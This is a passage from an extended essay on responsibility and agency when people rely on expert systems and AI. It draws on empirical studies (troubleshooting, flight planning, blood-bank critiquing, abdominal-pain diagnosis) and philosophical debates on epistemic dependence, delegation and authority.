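In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, who worked at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, explained why that last step is harder than it looks. He analysed an imaginary consultation program. The user starts a session, and the machine then controls the data collection. It displays a solution, and perhaps a justification if the user asks for one. The user accepts the solution or overrides it. Woods left readers to judge how many real systems worked this way, but MYCIN fits the description closely.

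A medical expert system cannot examine a patient or give an injection. Its designers have automated the reasoning and left those tasks to a person. Woods argued that such designers are using the human as an interface between the machine and its environment, though they may think they are designing an interface between the user and the machine. The user's job is to gather data for the program and filter out its bad answers.

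Designers who held this view tended to treat reluctant users as an obstacle. In 1983 Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal author, and Curtis Langlotz wrote that users might not accept a system even if its decisions were excellent. One remedy was to add useful extras, such as automatic report writing. Two other designers suggested letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought that doctors who avoided the systems were often reacting sensibly to a bad division of labour, which such extras would not fix.

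The job of filtering leads to what Woods called the responsibility-authority double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it proposes. Suppose the loan officer from the earlier example approves a baker whom the program has marked "refuse", and the baker defaults. She will have to explain why she overruled the program, but nobody will ask her to explain refusing a good customer on its advice. Woods expected users to go to one of two extremes. Some would never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Others would always reject its advice and look for reasons to call it unreliable.

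Consulting a human specialist usually avoids this problem. A doctor who refers a patient to a surgeon generally hands over both authority and responsibility, so the surgeon decides and answers for the operation. Nobody can hand responsibility to a program in the same way.

Woods also doubted that people were good at spotting a machine's mistakes, and said that researchers knew very little about how well people did this. A user could solve the problem independently and compare answers, but then the program saves no work. A user who hasn't followed the problem from the start is poorly prepared to take over when the program fails. Woods quoted an account of a program for laying out computer chips, which would shut the engineer out of the process and then finish with five wires unconnected. The engineer didn't know why the program had placed anything where it did, and had to rethink the layout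 from the beginning.

Woods based his alternative partly on studies of people advising other people. James Alty and Michael Coombs had observed university computer users who went to an advisory service for help. In the bad sessions, the adviser asked for a few specific facts, thought about them, and announced a solution with little explanation. The solution usually worked, but it often solved a narrower problem than the one the visitor had. In the good sessions, adviser and visitor shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods concluded that a useful program should help its user think, for instance by warning about side effects or answering "what would happen if" questions.

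This was an analysis, not an experiment. Woods wrote that researchers had already observed the double bind, citing work on decision aids that used no artificial intelligence and on an automated steel mill. He and two colleagues then studied people using a real expert system.

### Technicians who followed and technicians who steered

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. Its designers had made the technicians intermediaries between the program and the equipment. The program displayed an instruction, such as a measurement to take. The technician carried it out and typed in the result, and the program selected the next instruction. If all went well, it eventually named the faulty part.

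Things often went wrong when technicians used expert systems. A technician might misread an instruction or enter a wrong value, or the machine might have a fault that the rules didn't cover. The program couldn't detect these problems because all its information came through the technician.

The passive technicians worked as the designers had intended. They carried out each instruction and typed in the answer, even when the program was following a path that could not lead to the fault. The active technicians did not keep to this role, and they were more successful. They formed their own ideas about what was wrong, considered whether each instruction made sense, and steered the program back when it was on the wrong path.

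The technicians chose how to use the program, so the active ones may have been more skilled. If so, their success doesn't show that passive use makes anyone worse. But that explanation would also be a problem for the designers, because their program would need users who already knew a good deal about finding faults. An employer who bought it so that less skilled people could do the repairs would then get passive use.

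### Pilots and the gap between two storms

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a controlled experiment that assigned 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to one of three versions of a computer planning tool. The pilots had to change an aircraft's route to avoid bad weather. Ten of them sketched routes themselves by clicking on navigation points one by one, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also request the shortest route that stayed within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, but the computer displayed its own suggestion as soon as the case began.

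All the pilots worked on the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers made sure that the computer's first suggestion was poor. The program treated weather forecasts as fact, so when it searched for a route free of turbulence and rain, it chose an eastern one that ran between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have merged. A route to the west would have been better.

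The eastern route was chosen by one of the ten pilots who only sketched, three of the ten who could request a route, and four of the ten who saw the suggestion at once. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, reports that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and a gap at least that wide would occur about three times in ten even if the design made no difference.

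The first case provides firmer evidence that the design mattered. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with route-finding help flew the computer's route, which passed just north of a line of storms. Of the ten who sketched, only two flew that route, and six kept farther from the storms. Differences this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Both choices were reasonable on this flight, but the pilots had clearly thought about different things.

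The pilots' remarks as they worked suggest why. Pilots who sketched a route had to pick one leg at a time. At one navigation point the next leg passed close to the storm, and pilots who had zoomed in to choose it began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. The sketching pilots were more cautious because they had to look closely at the risky leg, not because they were more cautious by nature, since the researchers had assigned the groups at random.

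Layton and colleagues argue against attributing the poor choices in the third case to blind trust in the computer. Nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched. Several of the pilots who got a suggestion ruled out the western route solely because of moderate turbulence near its end, then went back to the computer's route without examining it as severely. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

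These pilots were experts, had the final say, and could explore as many alternatives as they liked, which is what people usually demand when they want a human in charge. They used those powers, but the suggestion still influenced which route they accepted by default and which one they needed reasons to choose. A veto offers little protection against this influence, because the person using it doesn't feel overruled.

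Pilots who sketched their own routes also made poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3 percent more fuel than they would have on the northern route, which 19 of the 20 pilots with route-finding help took. Three of the sketching pilots never looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system, which took 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route, and the one who chose the gap between the storms found it without any help. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should find the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose between them, so that a person would still have to compare the options.

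A later paper by Smith and colleagues (1997), *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, also drew on 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. It reached the same conclusion about timing. A recommendation that appears while people are still making sense of a problem affects how they see the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly bias them towards a poor decision.

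### Letting the person go first

If an early suggestion causes the trouble, one remedy is a critiquing system, which comments on a decision the user has already proposed instead of offering its own first. MYCIN's builders had originally planned something close to this. By 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe had adapted another consultation program to critique users' decisions, and Woods described such systems as a promising alternative to the go-between's role.

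Blood banks were a good place to test the idea. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies a patient's blood contains, because the wrong donor blood could cause a dangerous reaction. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells with known markers, sees which samples react, and rules out antibodies one by one, with many chances to rule out an antibody that is present by mistake.

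Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a program that checked for such mistakes. Technologists solved cases on the screen, marking antibodies as ruled out or still possible, and the program criticized steps that looked wrong. Across four cases, technologists who received these criticisms misdiagnosed significantly less often than a group with no decision support (p < 0.000005).

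A figure that small makes luck a very poor explanation, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the program prevented. The comparison shows that a program can reduce errors while still letting the user answer first. It doesn't prove that critiquing the user's answer is better than giving one first, because the other group got no help. Combined with the flight-planning results, though, it is a fairly good reason to prefer that the person go first.

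The same research group built a program for teaching this skill. Obradovich, Smith and colleagues compared two groups of 15 students. The first group's instructor used the program with its tutoring functions on, while the second group used a version with those functions off. The first group went from no correct answers on a case before the lesson to 87 percent correct afterwards. The second group improved by 20 percent. An instructor was teaching with the program, so the first group's gain wasn't due to the software alone. But the students in that group learned the skill, which suggests that an expert system doesn't necessarily do its users' thinking for them.

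Engineers at Xerox tried something similar in industry with Pride, a system that helped design the rollers that move paper through a copier. Bobrow and colleagues, who worked for the company, describe one check that required a roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as its partner. If a design broke the rule, the program could advise widening the first roller or narrowing the second, and it prompted the engineer for guidance when neither change worked. In one trial, Pride found flaws in an engineer's design, helped locate the cause and proposed a new version. Pride could generate designs as well as check them, so it wasn't purely a critic. But its builders expected the program always to lack some design knowledge, which gave the engineer a real part in the work.

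A critiquing program can only comment on a proposal someone has already made, so it gives little help to a technologist who doesn't know where to begin. It also saves less time than a program that simply gives an answer, which may explain why an employer in a hurry would choose the latter.

### Doctors whose own diagnoses improved

The largest study of the period tested a program that did offer its own answers, and its conclusion was positive. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) followed 16,737 patients with sudden stomach pain and more than 250 doctors at eight British centres. Appendicitis and a harmless stomach ache can look alike at first, and junior doctors usually see the patient first.

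The program compared each patient's symptoms with the records of 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries. It then calculated how likely each disease was using Bayes's theorem, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It was not a rule-based expert system, but its users were in much the same position as MYCIN's, collecting the findings and receiving a diagnosis from the machine.

The first doctor to see the patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6 percent of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3 percent afterwards. Operations that found nothing requiring surgery fell from 313 a year to 174, and the share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgeons removed them fell by about half. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent of patients, a change small enough to be due to chance.

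In four of the hospitals, the researchers tried to find out which part of the package was responsible for the improvement. Doctors who only filled in a structured form listing the findings to record went from 45.7 to 56.7 percent correct. Encouraging doctors to use the computer as well brought the figure to 64.8 percent. When doctors also received regular feedback on their own performance, every hospital reached at least 68 percent. In a statistical analysis, the forms and the computers accounted for about equal shares of the improvement.

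The doctors had to fill in a form for the computer, which resembles the job Woods complained about, but they needed the findings they entered for their own work too, and they still had to make a diagnosis. Adams and colleagues suspected that the arrangement had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly. They also considered whether doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer and lose their ability to decide, and wrote that this seemed not to have happened. They did not test it, which would have required taking the program away and measuring the doctors again.

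The trial also compared one period with another instead of randomly assigning patients or doctors, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes in the hospitals, or from doctors knowing somebody was checking. One of the researchers, Tim de Dombal, had led the development of the program. Three years later, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reported much less encouraging results from 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version in 56 to 62 percent, while the clinicians were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

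Sutton compared the program with the doctors, while Adams and colleagues measured how doctors performed when they had the program, the forms and sometimes the feedback. A program that diagnoses worse than a doctor can still remind that doctor to check for a tender spot. But if the reminder is what helps, a hospital could get much of the benefit from a paper form, which costs almost nothing and doesn't suggest a diagnosis.

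### Programs that people could ignore

The troubleshooting system came closest to turning its users into clerks. It decided which facts mattered and in what order, and it left technicians so little of the reasoning that the passive ones couldn't tell when the system had gone wrong. MYCIN had much the same design. The automatic flight planner left pilots far more freedom but still weakened their influence over the result. The blood-bank critic and the forms for abdominal pain avoided most of these problems because users had to form a view themselves, with the evidence in front of them. XCON is harder to classify because it removed the editors from most orders altogether, but the little evidence available suggests they were glad.

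Every system here except XCON nearly always left the final decision to a person. The better designs gave that person something to do earlier. A rule such as "always leave the final decision to a person" therefore misses most of what made those designs better.

Much of the loss critics feared never occurred, because people didn't use the programs. MYCIN is the clearest case, but use was patchy even in the successful trial of abdominal diagnosis. The researchers encouraged doctors to consult the computer for 7,757 patients. The doctors did so personally for 3,451 of them, or 44.5 percent, and a research assistant entered the data for another 2,298. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey, about 30 percent said the system was time-consuming to use when they were busy. The few doctors who disliked it ignored it. The oil-services company Schlumberger had to rebuild its expert system for interpreting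 borehole measurements because the first version was so slow that it held up the experts it was meant to help.

This offers little comfort to either critics or enthusiasts. A physician who ignored MYCIN kept all of their agency, but the patient may have missed advice as good as a specialist's. Physicians didn't need a critiquing system or any other special design to protect their agency, because they could leave the terminal switched off. An authorizer at American Express worked for the company that had installed the program, so they had less choice about whether to look at the screen.

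## Is a person who depends on a machine's verdict still responsible for acting on it?

Suppose an authorizer at American Express refused a good customer because the company's expert system recommended it. The authorizer had the final say, but no time to check the recommendation while the customer stood at the till. Woods would have recognised the double bind he described and blamed the design of the job. The case also raises the moral question of whether other people can fairly demand that the authorizer answer for the refusal. In this debate, being responsible mostly means being answerable, or owing others an explanation and a justification, which is a separate matter from deserving blame.

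### Van den Hoven's argument

In *Moral Responsibility, Public Office and Information Technology* (1998), the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people who depend on a machine's verdict can lose their responsibility for acting on it. He was writing about expert information systems, by which he meant any computers that supply information for people's decisions, with or without advice on what to do. Examples include a police database of stolen cars and MYCIN.

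He accepted that such systems let people do intellectual work they could not otherwise do. But as van den Hoven explains in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he feared that users' "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". They might depend on their tools so heavily that they could no longer think for themselves about what was right, or account to others for what they had done.

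Van den Hoven's argument starts from epistemic dependence, which the philosopher John Hardwig described in 1985. A person is epistemically dependent on an expert when they have good reason to believe the expert's claim but cannot assess it themselves. Hardwig could not check Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, but he had good reason to think that physicists could, so rejecting their conclusion would have been irrational. Van den Hoven thought that users of an expert information system depend on it in the same way.

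Dependence on a machine removes a user's responsibility only if she also works in what van den Hoven called an epistemic niche, where four conditions hold together. First, the system is inscrutable, because nobody can see or keep track of everything its computers are doing. Second, the user is under pressure, because she must decide quickly and without outside expertise. Third, the system may contain errors, such as bugs, a mistaken model of the world, faults that testing missed, or strange behaviour caused by connecting several systems. It may also be brittle, failing abruptly on cases its designers did not foresee. Fourth, the system is opaque, meaning that the user cannot question it as people normally would to find out who is an expert and how far to rely on their opinion. Van den Hoven presented opacity as a result of the other three conditions.

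Van den Hoven called a user who depends on a system and works in such a niche "epistemically enslaved". People cannot choose their beliefs at will, and this user's training has taught her to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate. He concluded that she has no choice but to believe what it displays. Because she doesn't know the grounds for her beliefs, she lacks intellectual autonomy, and therefore can't decide for herself what to do or fully justify it to anybody else. Those abilities are part of moral autonomy, so in his view she is not morally responsible if the system's error leads to a disaster.

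In one of van den Hoven's cases, police officers in France relied on a computer that had wrongly listed a car as stolen, and they shot and killed its driver. His argument implies that if the officers were epistemically enslaved, they caused the death but were not morally responsible for it.

### Mechanics, runways and stolen cars

Emma Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, objected that this kind of dependence is ordinary. People rely on engineers and mechanics whose work they usually lack the skill to question, and who may have made mistakes. Inscrutability and error come with nearly all expertise, and Rooksby thought that opacity added nothing separate, so pressure is the only extra condition. By van den Hoven's definition, she could be enslaved to her mechanic, to the makers of her power tools and even to her own glasses. If being enslaved in this sense were enough to excuse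 people, they would be responsible for far less than anyone supposes.

The comparison with mechanics is less convincing on the question of who is responsible for a mistake. A driver whose brakes were badly fitted can point to a mechanic who should have known better. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their actions. On this view, they can rely on an AI program but not trust it, and they rely on it blindly if they can't see how it works. Rooksby's answer was that ordinary equipment can also fail without its designer or builder being at fault.

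Relying on something inscrutable can also be sensible. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, recalls that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations that were inscrutable in practice. These simulations estimate a result by repeating a calculation with random numbers. But physicists can usually rerun a simulation the following week, while police officers at the roadside don't have that time, so the pressure on the officers matters more than the complexity of their computer.

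Rooksby also denied that users must believe what the system displays. She borrowed a distinction from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. To believe a claim is to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to decide to reason and act as if it were. An air traffic controller's system might show a clear runway when she has just seen a plane heading towards it. She may believe her eyes but accept the system's report, because it is generally far more reliable than she is. If a crash follows, she can argue that it was rational to defer to the system, but she can't claim that it compelled her.

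Accepting the report still doesn't settle what she should do. Suppose the system is right in nine out of ten such disagreements. The runway is then probably clear, but a one-in-ten chance of a collision is more than enough reason to send the arriving plane around again.

Rooksby's strongest objection is that the French officers chose how to respond to the listing. Following the philosopher Ronald Milo, she held that ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have avoided the ignorance and, given the ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers may have had no way of knowing that the listing was wrong. But it only identified the car as stolen and did not recommend any action. If they had less deadly options, they could have avoided killing the driver even while believing the listing, so they are answerable for the shooting.

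Similar errors elsewhere have ended without the driver's death. The Los Angeles Times' *Dossier Society* describes the case of Suke Emma, whom Boston police arrested at gunpoint and jailed overnight because a computer report wrongly listed his family's car as stolen. Privacy International's *ANPR database error leads to wrongful arrest* covers a lawsuit that Brian Hofer, the chair of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, filed in 2018. Police had stopped him at gunpoint after a licence plate reader flagged his rental car, which had been stolen months earlier but was no longer missing. The officers in both cases had much the same false information as the French police. The circumstances may have differed in important ways, but officers can clearly respond to a false listing in more than one way.

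Rooksby accepted that this objection fails when a system gives orders and the user has no reasonable alternative. Many systems, like the loan officer's, fall between giving orders and only reporting facts, because they recommend a response and make it harder to choose another.

### A duty to obey the machine

A more recent version of van den Hoven's argument does not depend on what the user believes. In *Physicians' Professional Role in Clinical Care*, Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) discuss AI systems in hospitals, such as a program that warns intensive care staff that a patient's circulation is about to fail. They argue that doctors have a moral reason to follow such a system because it is arguably the most advanced support available. A doctor who ignores it takes a moral risk that she can justify only on solid independent grounds, which she often can't gather in the time she has.

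Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, call dependence on a machine's output harmful when people are morally obliged to comply with the output because they cannot check it.

This version avoids Rooksby's point about belief, since a doctor may think the warning is wrong and still have a duty to act on it. But that duty doesn't remove her responsibility. If the system has a better record than she does, she can give the patient's family that as a good explanation for following it. She has lost some agency because she can't assess the medical reasons for the treatment, but she is still answerable for giving it.

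The duty also depends on that record. Advanced technology may still be less accurate than the person using it, as Sutton found with the program for diagnosing abdominal pain. A duty to obey that program would have harmed patients.

Many medical decisions also leave time to find grounds independent of the machine's verdict. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a stable 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, would give no treatment and monitor the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter. The patient also worries about the drugs after bad experiences with them, and the system may be unable to take this into account. Dr Parker can therefore give reasons for disagreeing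 with the system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma reject any general rule that doctors should defer to the system, overrule it or ask a colleague, partly because the doctor and the system might both be wrong, or each be partly right.

### Preparing in advance

Van den Hoven did not want epistemic enslavement to become a complete excuse. He proposed that anyone with a task also has a "meta-task responsibility", a duty to make sure beforehand that they can do the task without causing harm. An air traffic controller can't check her system while two planes are approaching, but she could have complained about it earlier. If she didn't, her enslavement is at best a partial excuse.

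Rooksby thought this asked too much of individuals. She imagined a man who takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday to buy meat for his dog. He should keep his Saturdays free and know which bus to catch. A duty to make sure the butcher has the meat is rather far-fetched, unless it means only taking reasonable steps. Under such a duty, an employee in a large organisation would have to make sure her equipment worked, and that her colleagues, her superiors and everyone they relied on did their jobs.

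Most employees couldn't find bugs that the system's own designers missed, even if they tried. If they hired an expert to look, they couldn't assess the expert's verdict either, so they would depend on the expert instead of the system.

Information systems also mix data people have entered with results computers have produced, and users often can't tell which is which. An out-of-date listing of a stolen car looks the same to an officer on patrol whether a clerk forgot to delete it or a program failed to pass on the deletion. Rooksby pointed out that a junior employee could even become responsible for discovering that her superiors had given her false information.

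Rooksby concluded that the duty to prepare belongs first to the organisation, which should divide it among staff effectively and fairly. Staff with supervisory duties need extra time for them, and everyone who uses the system needs better training. Most employees spend only part of the day in an epistemic niche, so they can use quieter hours to think about how the system behaves and report anything odd. Rooksby also suggested internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres for employees who notice that the organisation has neglected its duty.

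This division of labour is more realistic than van den Hoven's, but Rooksby admitted that it might leave no obvious person to answer for a disaster, and called that "a different sort of problem". The problem is serious because people can easily ignore a duty they share with everybody else. Digital's practice of naming a person responsible for each type of error in XCON would solve much of it.

Van den Hoven has since moved some way towards Rooksby's position. He and Pozzi say designers have a duty to build working environments in which doctors can keep their autonomy and responsibility. Doctors share that duty, individually and as a group.

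### Blaming the computer, nobody or the nearest person

According to a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Trystan Goetze discusses the slide in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA. Friedman and Kahn (1992), in *Human agency and responsible computing*, worried that people blame computers anyway. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their view, a program that interacts like a person creates the illusion that an intermediary made the decision. The illusion is especially strong if the program carries out its own decisions or has a reputation as an expert. They recommended interfaces that let users handle files and objects directly, so that nobody seems to stand between the user and the result. The best objection is that the computer often does take part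 in the decision. If a bank's program sends refusals that nobody has read, making its screen less human-like won't give those decisions back to the loan officer. One can agree with Moor that computers decide and still agree with Friedman and Kahn that people are responsible.

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. On the standard account she used, an action needs an agent whose mental states, including an intention to act, cause an outward event that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Computers cause such events but have no mental states. They still aren't morally neutral like stones, because people designed them to respond in particular ways. Johnson gave the example of a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their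 intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Her claim that computers can never be moral agents is the weak point, because she also said that nobody can know whether the unpredictability of some computers resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but not to rule it out. Her account of the landmine doesn't depend on ruling it out.

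Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody responsible. People are normally responsible only for what they could control and foresee, but a learning machine changes its own behaviour during use, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Johnson gives the best reply. She imagined a program that breaks into computers and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it does, but they know that they don't know, and are engaging in "risky behavior". They can be held responsible for taking that risk even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. This leaves a smaller gap for harms that occur despite reasonable care. Goetze would ask developers and users to take responsibility for these harms as parents do for a child's bad behaviour, which means explaining what happened,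 apologising and putting it right. He thinks they should replace any system whose decisions nobody can explain.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which people blame somebody who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The loan officer would be one if the bank blamed her for a midnight refusal she could have stopped only in theory. The main objection is that the nearest person sometimes deserves the blame. Calling the French officers a moral crumple zone would excuse them too easily if they could have held their fire. Elish's idea is a good reason to investigate how much control an operator had before deciding whether they deserve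 the blame.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Suppose the bank's AI agent has prepared a loan offer for the baker, and the loan officer receives a request to approve the offer and the transfer of the money. She is epistemically dependent on the agent if she has good reason to think it reliable but can't assess its conclusion herself. Whether she is also in an epistemic niche depends on van den Hoven's four conditions.

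Language models are inscrutable. MYCIN could print the rule behind each step, but a language model has no such list of rules, and even specialists often can't explain its output. The officer may be able to read a log of the files the agent opened and the emails it sent, which helps her check what it did, but the log of a long task may be more than she can follow.

The error condition also holds, and errors become more likely as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The officer sees the request at the end of the task, but the mistake may have happened at step three.

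The condition of pressure usually isn't met. The baker's loan can wait until tomorrow, and the officer can phone him or ask a colleague. One exception is when an agent needs permission to shut down part of a computer network during an attack. But much of the pressure on people who approve an agent's actions comes from their employers, as it would if the bank expected the officer to clear forty requests before lunch.

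The agent is partly opaque. Unlike an old police database, it can answer the officer's questions, but its answers may not be good evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces actual evaluation, even when the system's facts are right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes that users should be able to find out what evidence supports a claim, how strong it is, what the system has assumed or left out, and how to challenge or override the output. The officer needs evidence she can check, so a link to the baker's bank statement would help her more than another paragraph about why the loan is sound.

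Without pressure, the officer depends on the agent but is not epistemically enslaved to it. She can reject the loan, change it or ask for more evidence, so she is responsible for approving it. When she has forty requests and no evidence on the screen, she is much closer to the person van den Hoven described, and the manager who set that pace is more responsible than she is.

Her approval also covers only what the bank asked her to approve. If the agent sent the baker's accounts to the wrong address while preparing the offer, she may have had no chance to stop it. The people who decided that the agent could send emails without approval are primarily responsible for that mistake.

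## When is it reasonable to let a machine decide?

The bank's managers are responsible for the emails their agent sends without approval, but they may have been right to let it send them. An officer who had to approve every email would have less time to judge loans, and she might mistype as many addresses as the agent gets wrong. Delegation can extend people's agency in this way, but people can also delegate decisions they should have kept.

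### Transfer and abdication

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in Control*, argued that autonomous people can hand over many decisions. An autonomous person doesn't deliberate about everything and need not be the best judge of every matter. She can rely on someone else's knowledge as long as she can justify doing so. She stays in charge by watching for prominent signs that something has gone wrong and by occasionally doing a fuller review.

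Patients already transfer some authority to doctors for good reasons, as when a woman takes the tablets her doctor prescribes without understanding the chemistry. Kuflik then imagines a doctor who is drunk, rambles about long-ago experiences and prescribes sex with himself. A patient who noticed all this and still obeyed him would have abdicated.

Kuflik distinguished several powers that people often treat as one thing, human control. A pilot with an unlimited power to override could take over from the autopilot whenever he liked, perhaps because he thought he could save 5 percent on fuel. If the computer flies better overall, he would usually make things worse. A narrower power would let him take over only in well-defined emergencies, such as when the plane is heading into the side of a mountain. Even if the computer is more reliable over a year of flights, the pilot may be more reliable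 at that moment. Background oversight is the power to review how the system has performed and to change or end its role.

Kuflik thought people could sometimes give up the power to override single decisions, but never background oversight. He argued that anyone with enough judgment to hand over a task responsibly also has enough to check how it is going, and is therefore responsible for checking. Kuflik doubted that he and Moor really disagreed, even about the computer-driven cars, since Moor also wanted people to keep questioning a machine's competence.

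The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of people being able to shut a machine down but not being ready to do it. An operator treating a 66-year-old man in Texas corrected a mistyped command, and a software fault made the machine deliver a fatal overdose. When the patient cried out, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thought that the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down, but he did not conclude that people should deliver radiation by hand.

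Kuflik's examples all involve errors that anyone could see. If a program set every dose 3 percent too high, only a review of many patients' results would reveal it. Background oversight therefore needs good records and people who can interpret them. Kuflik warned that people who lose touch with the experience on which a program was built will become more prone to error themselves. People also need an alternative to go back to if they are to end an arrangement, and Digital would have struggled to find one after years of relying on XCON.

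### Raz on deferring to an authority

Kuflik explained how to delegate without abdicating, but said less about when deferring is the better choice. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a general theory of when to defer, which he restated in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). He was writing about governments and laws, but the theory also applies well to machines.

Raz's theory answers a challenge from Robert Paul Wolff, who claimed, as Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, explains, that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If an autonomous person decides for herself what to do, it is hard to see how she could have a duty to do what somebody else tells her. Raz replied that an authority can be a service to the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his two main conditions:

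- A person follows the reasons that already apply to her better by obeying the authority than by trying to work out what those reasons require.
- On the matter in question, following those reasons well is more important than deciding for herself.

Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that takes. She also doesn't mind who decides about water toys. These two conditions give her good reason to obey the rule.

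Raz added that a legitimate directive replaces the reasons it was based on, much as a court's verdict settles a dispute. The member shouldn't weigh the ban against her own opinion of water slides, because that would bring back the mistakes the board was supposed to prevent.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (2019), the legal scholar Hugo Cyr applied Raz's ideas to governments that use AI. He distinguished a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A program that predicts floods accurately is a theoretical authority on floods, but its predictions alone don't oblige residents to leave their homes, because somebody still has to decide how much danger justifies an evacuation.

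### Choosing a dose

Suppose a program and an experienced doctor each choose a dose of a blood thinner for the same 100 patients. Too little allows clots to form, and too much causes bleeding. Later blood tests show which doses were right. The doctor and the program agree on 80 patients and are right about 76 of them. On the other 20, the program is right about 14, the doctor about 4, and neither about 2. The program therefore gets 90 doses right and the doctor 80.

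The doctor's patients receive 80 correct doses if she follows her own view whenever she and the program disagree, and 90 if she always defers to it. She can do better by overriding the program only when she has information it lacks, for example that a patient started taking another drug this morning. If she catches three of her four cases this way, the total rises to 93. But if she also overrides the program five times when it was right, the total falls to 88, which is worse than always deferring. Overriding helps patients only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

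In a dispute about Raz's theory, *Against Deference to Authority* argues that people will probably get better results from obeying out of habit, which they can break, than from ruling out their own reasons altogether. The doctor's 93 correct doses support that view, as long as she can recognise the exceptions. A follower of Raz could get the same result by limiting the program's authority to patients whose drug lists are up to date.

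Dosing also meets Raz's second condition, because patients want the right dose and rarely want to pick it themselves. Deferring to the program can even extend a patient's agency, since avoiding a stroke lets her do more of what she wants. Whether to take a blood thinner at all is a separate decision, and she may have strong views about it.

### Formulas against experts

The doctor's 80 and the program's 90 are invented figures, but psychologists have been comparing real experts with formulas for more than seventy years. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as students' grades and parole violations. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that the statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people and that clinical psychologists reacted with hostility.

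In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison, covering 136 psychological and medical studies, between experts' predictions and what they called mechanical prediction. As *Interest of a Joint Use of Two Diagnostic Tools of Burnout* explains, the term means any method that anyone can reproduce exactly and that needs no expert to interpret it. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, neither had a clear advantage. Someone who has to choose without further information should therefore pick the mechanical prediction, but shouldn't expect a large improvement every time.

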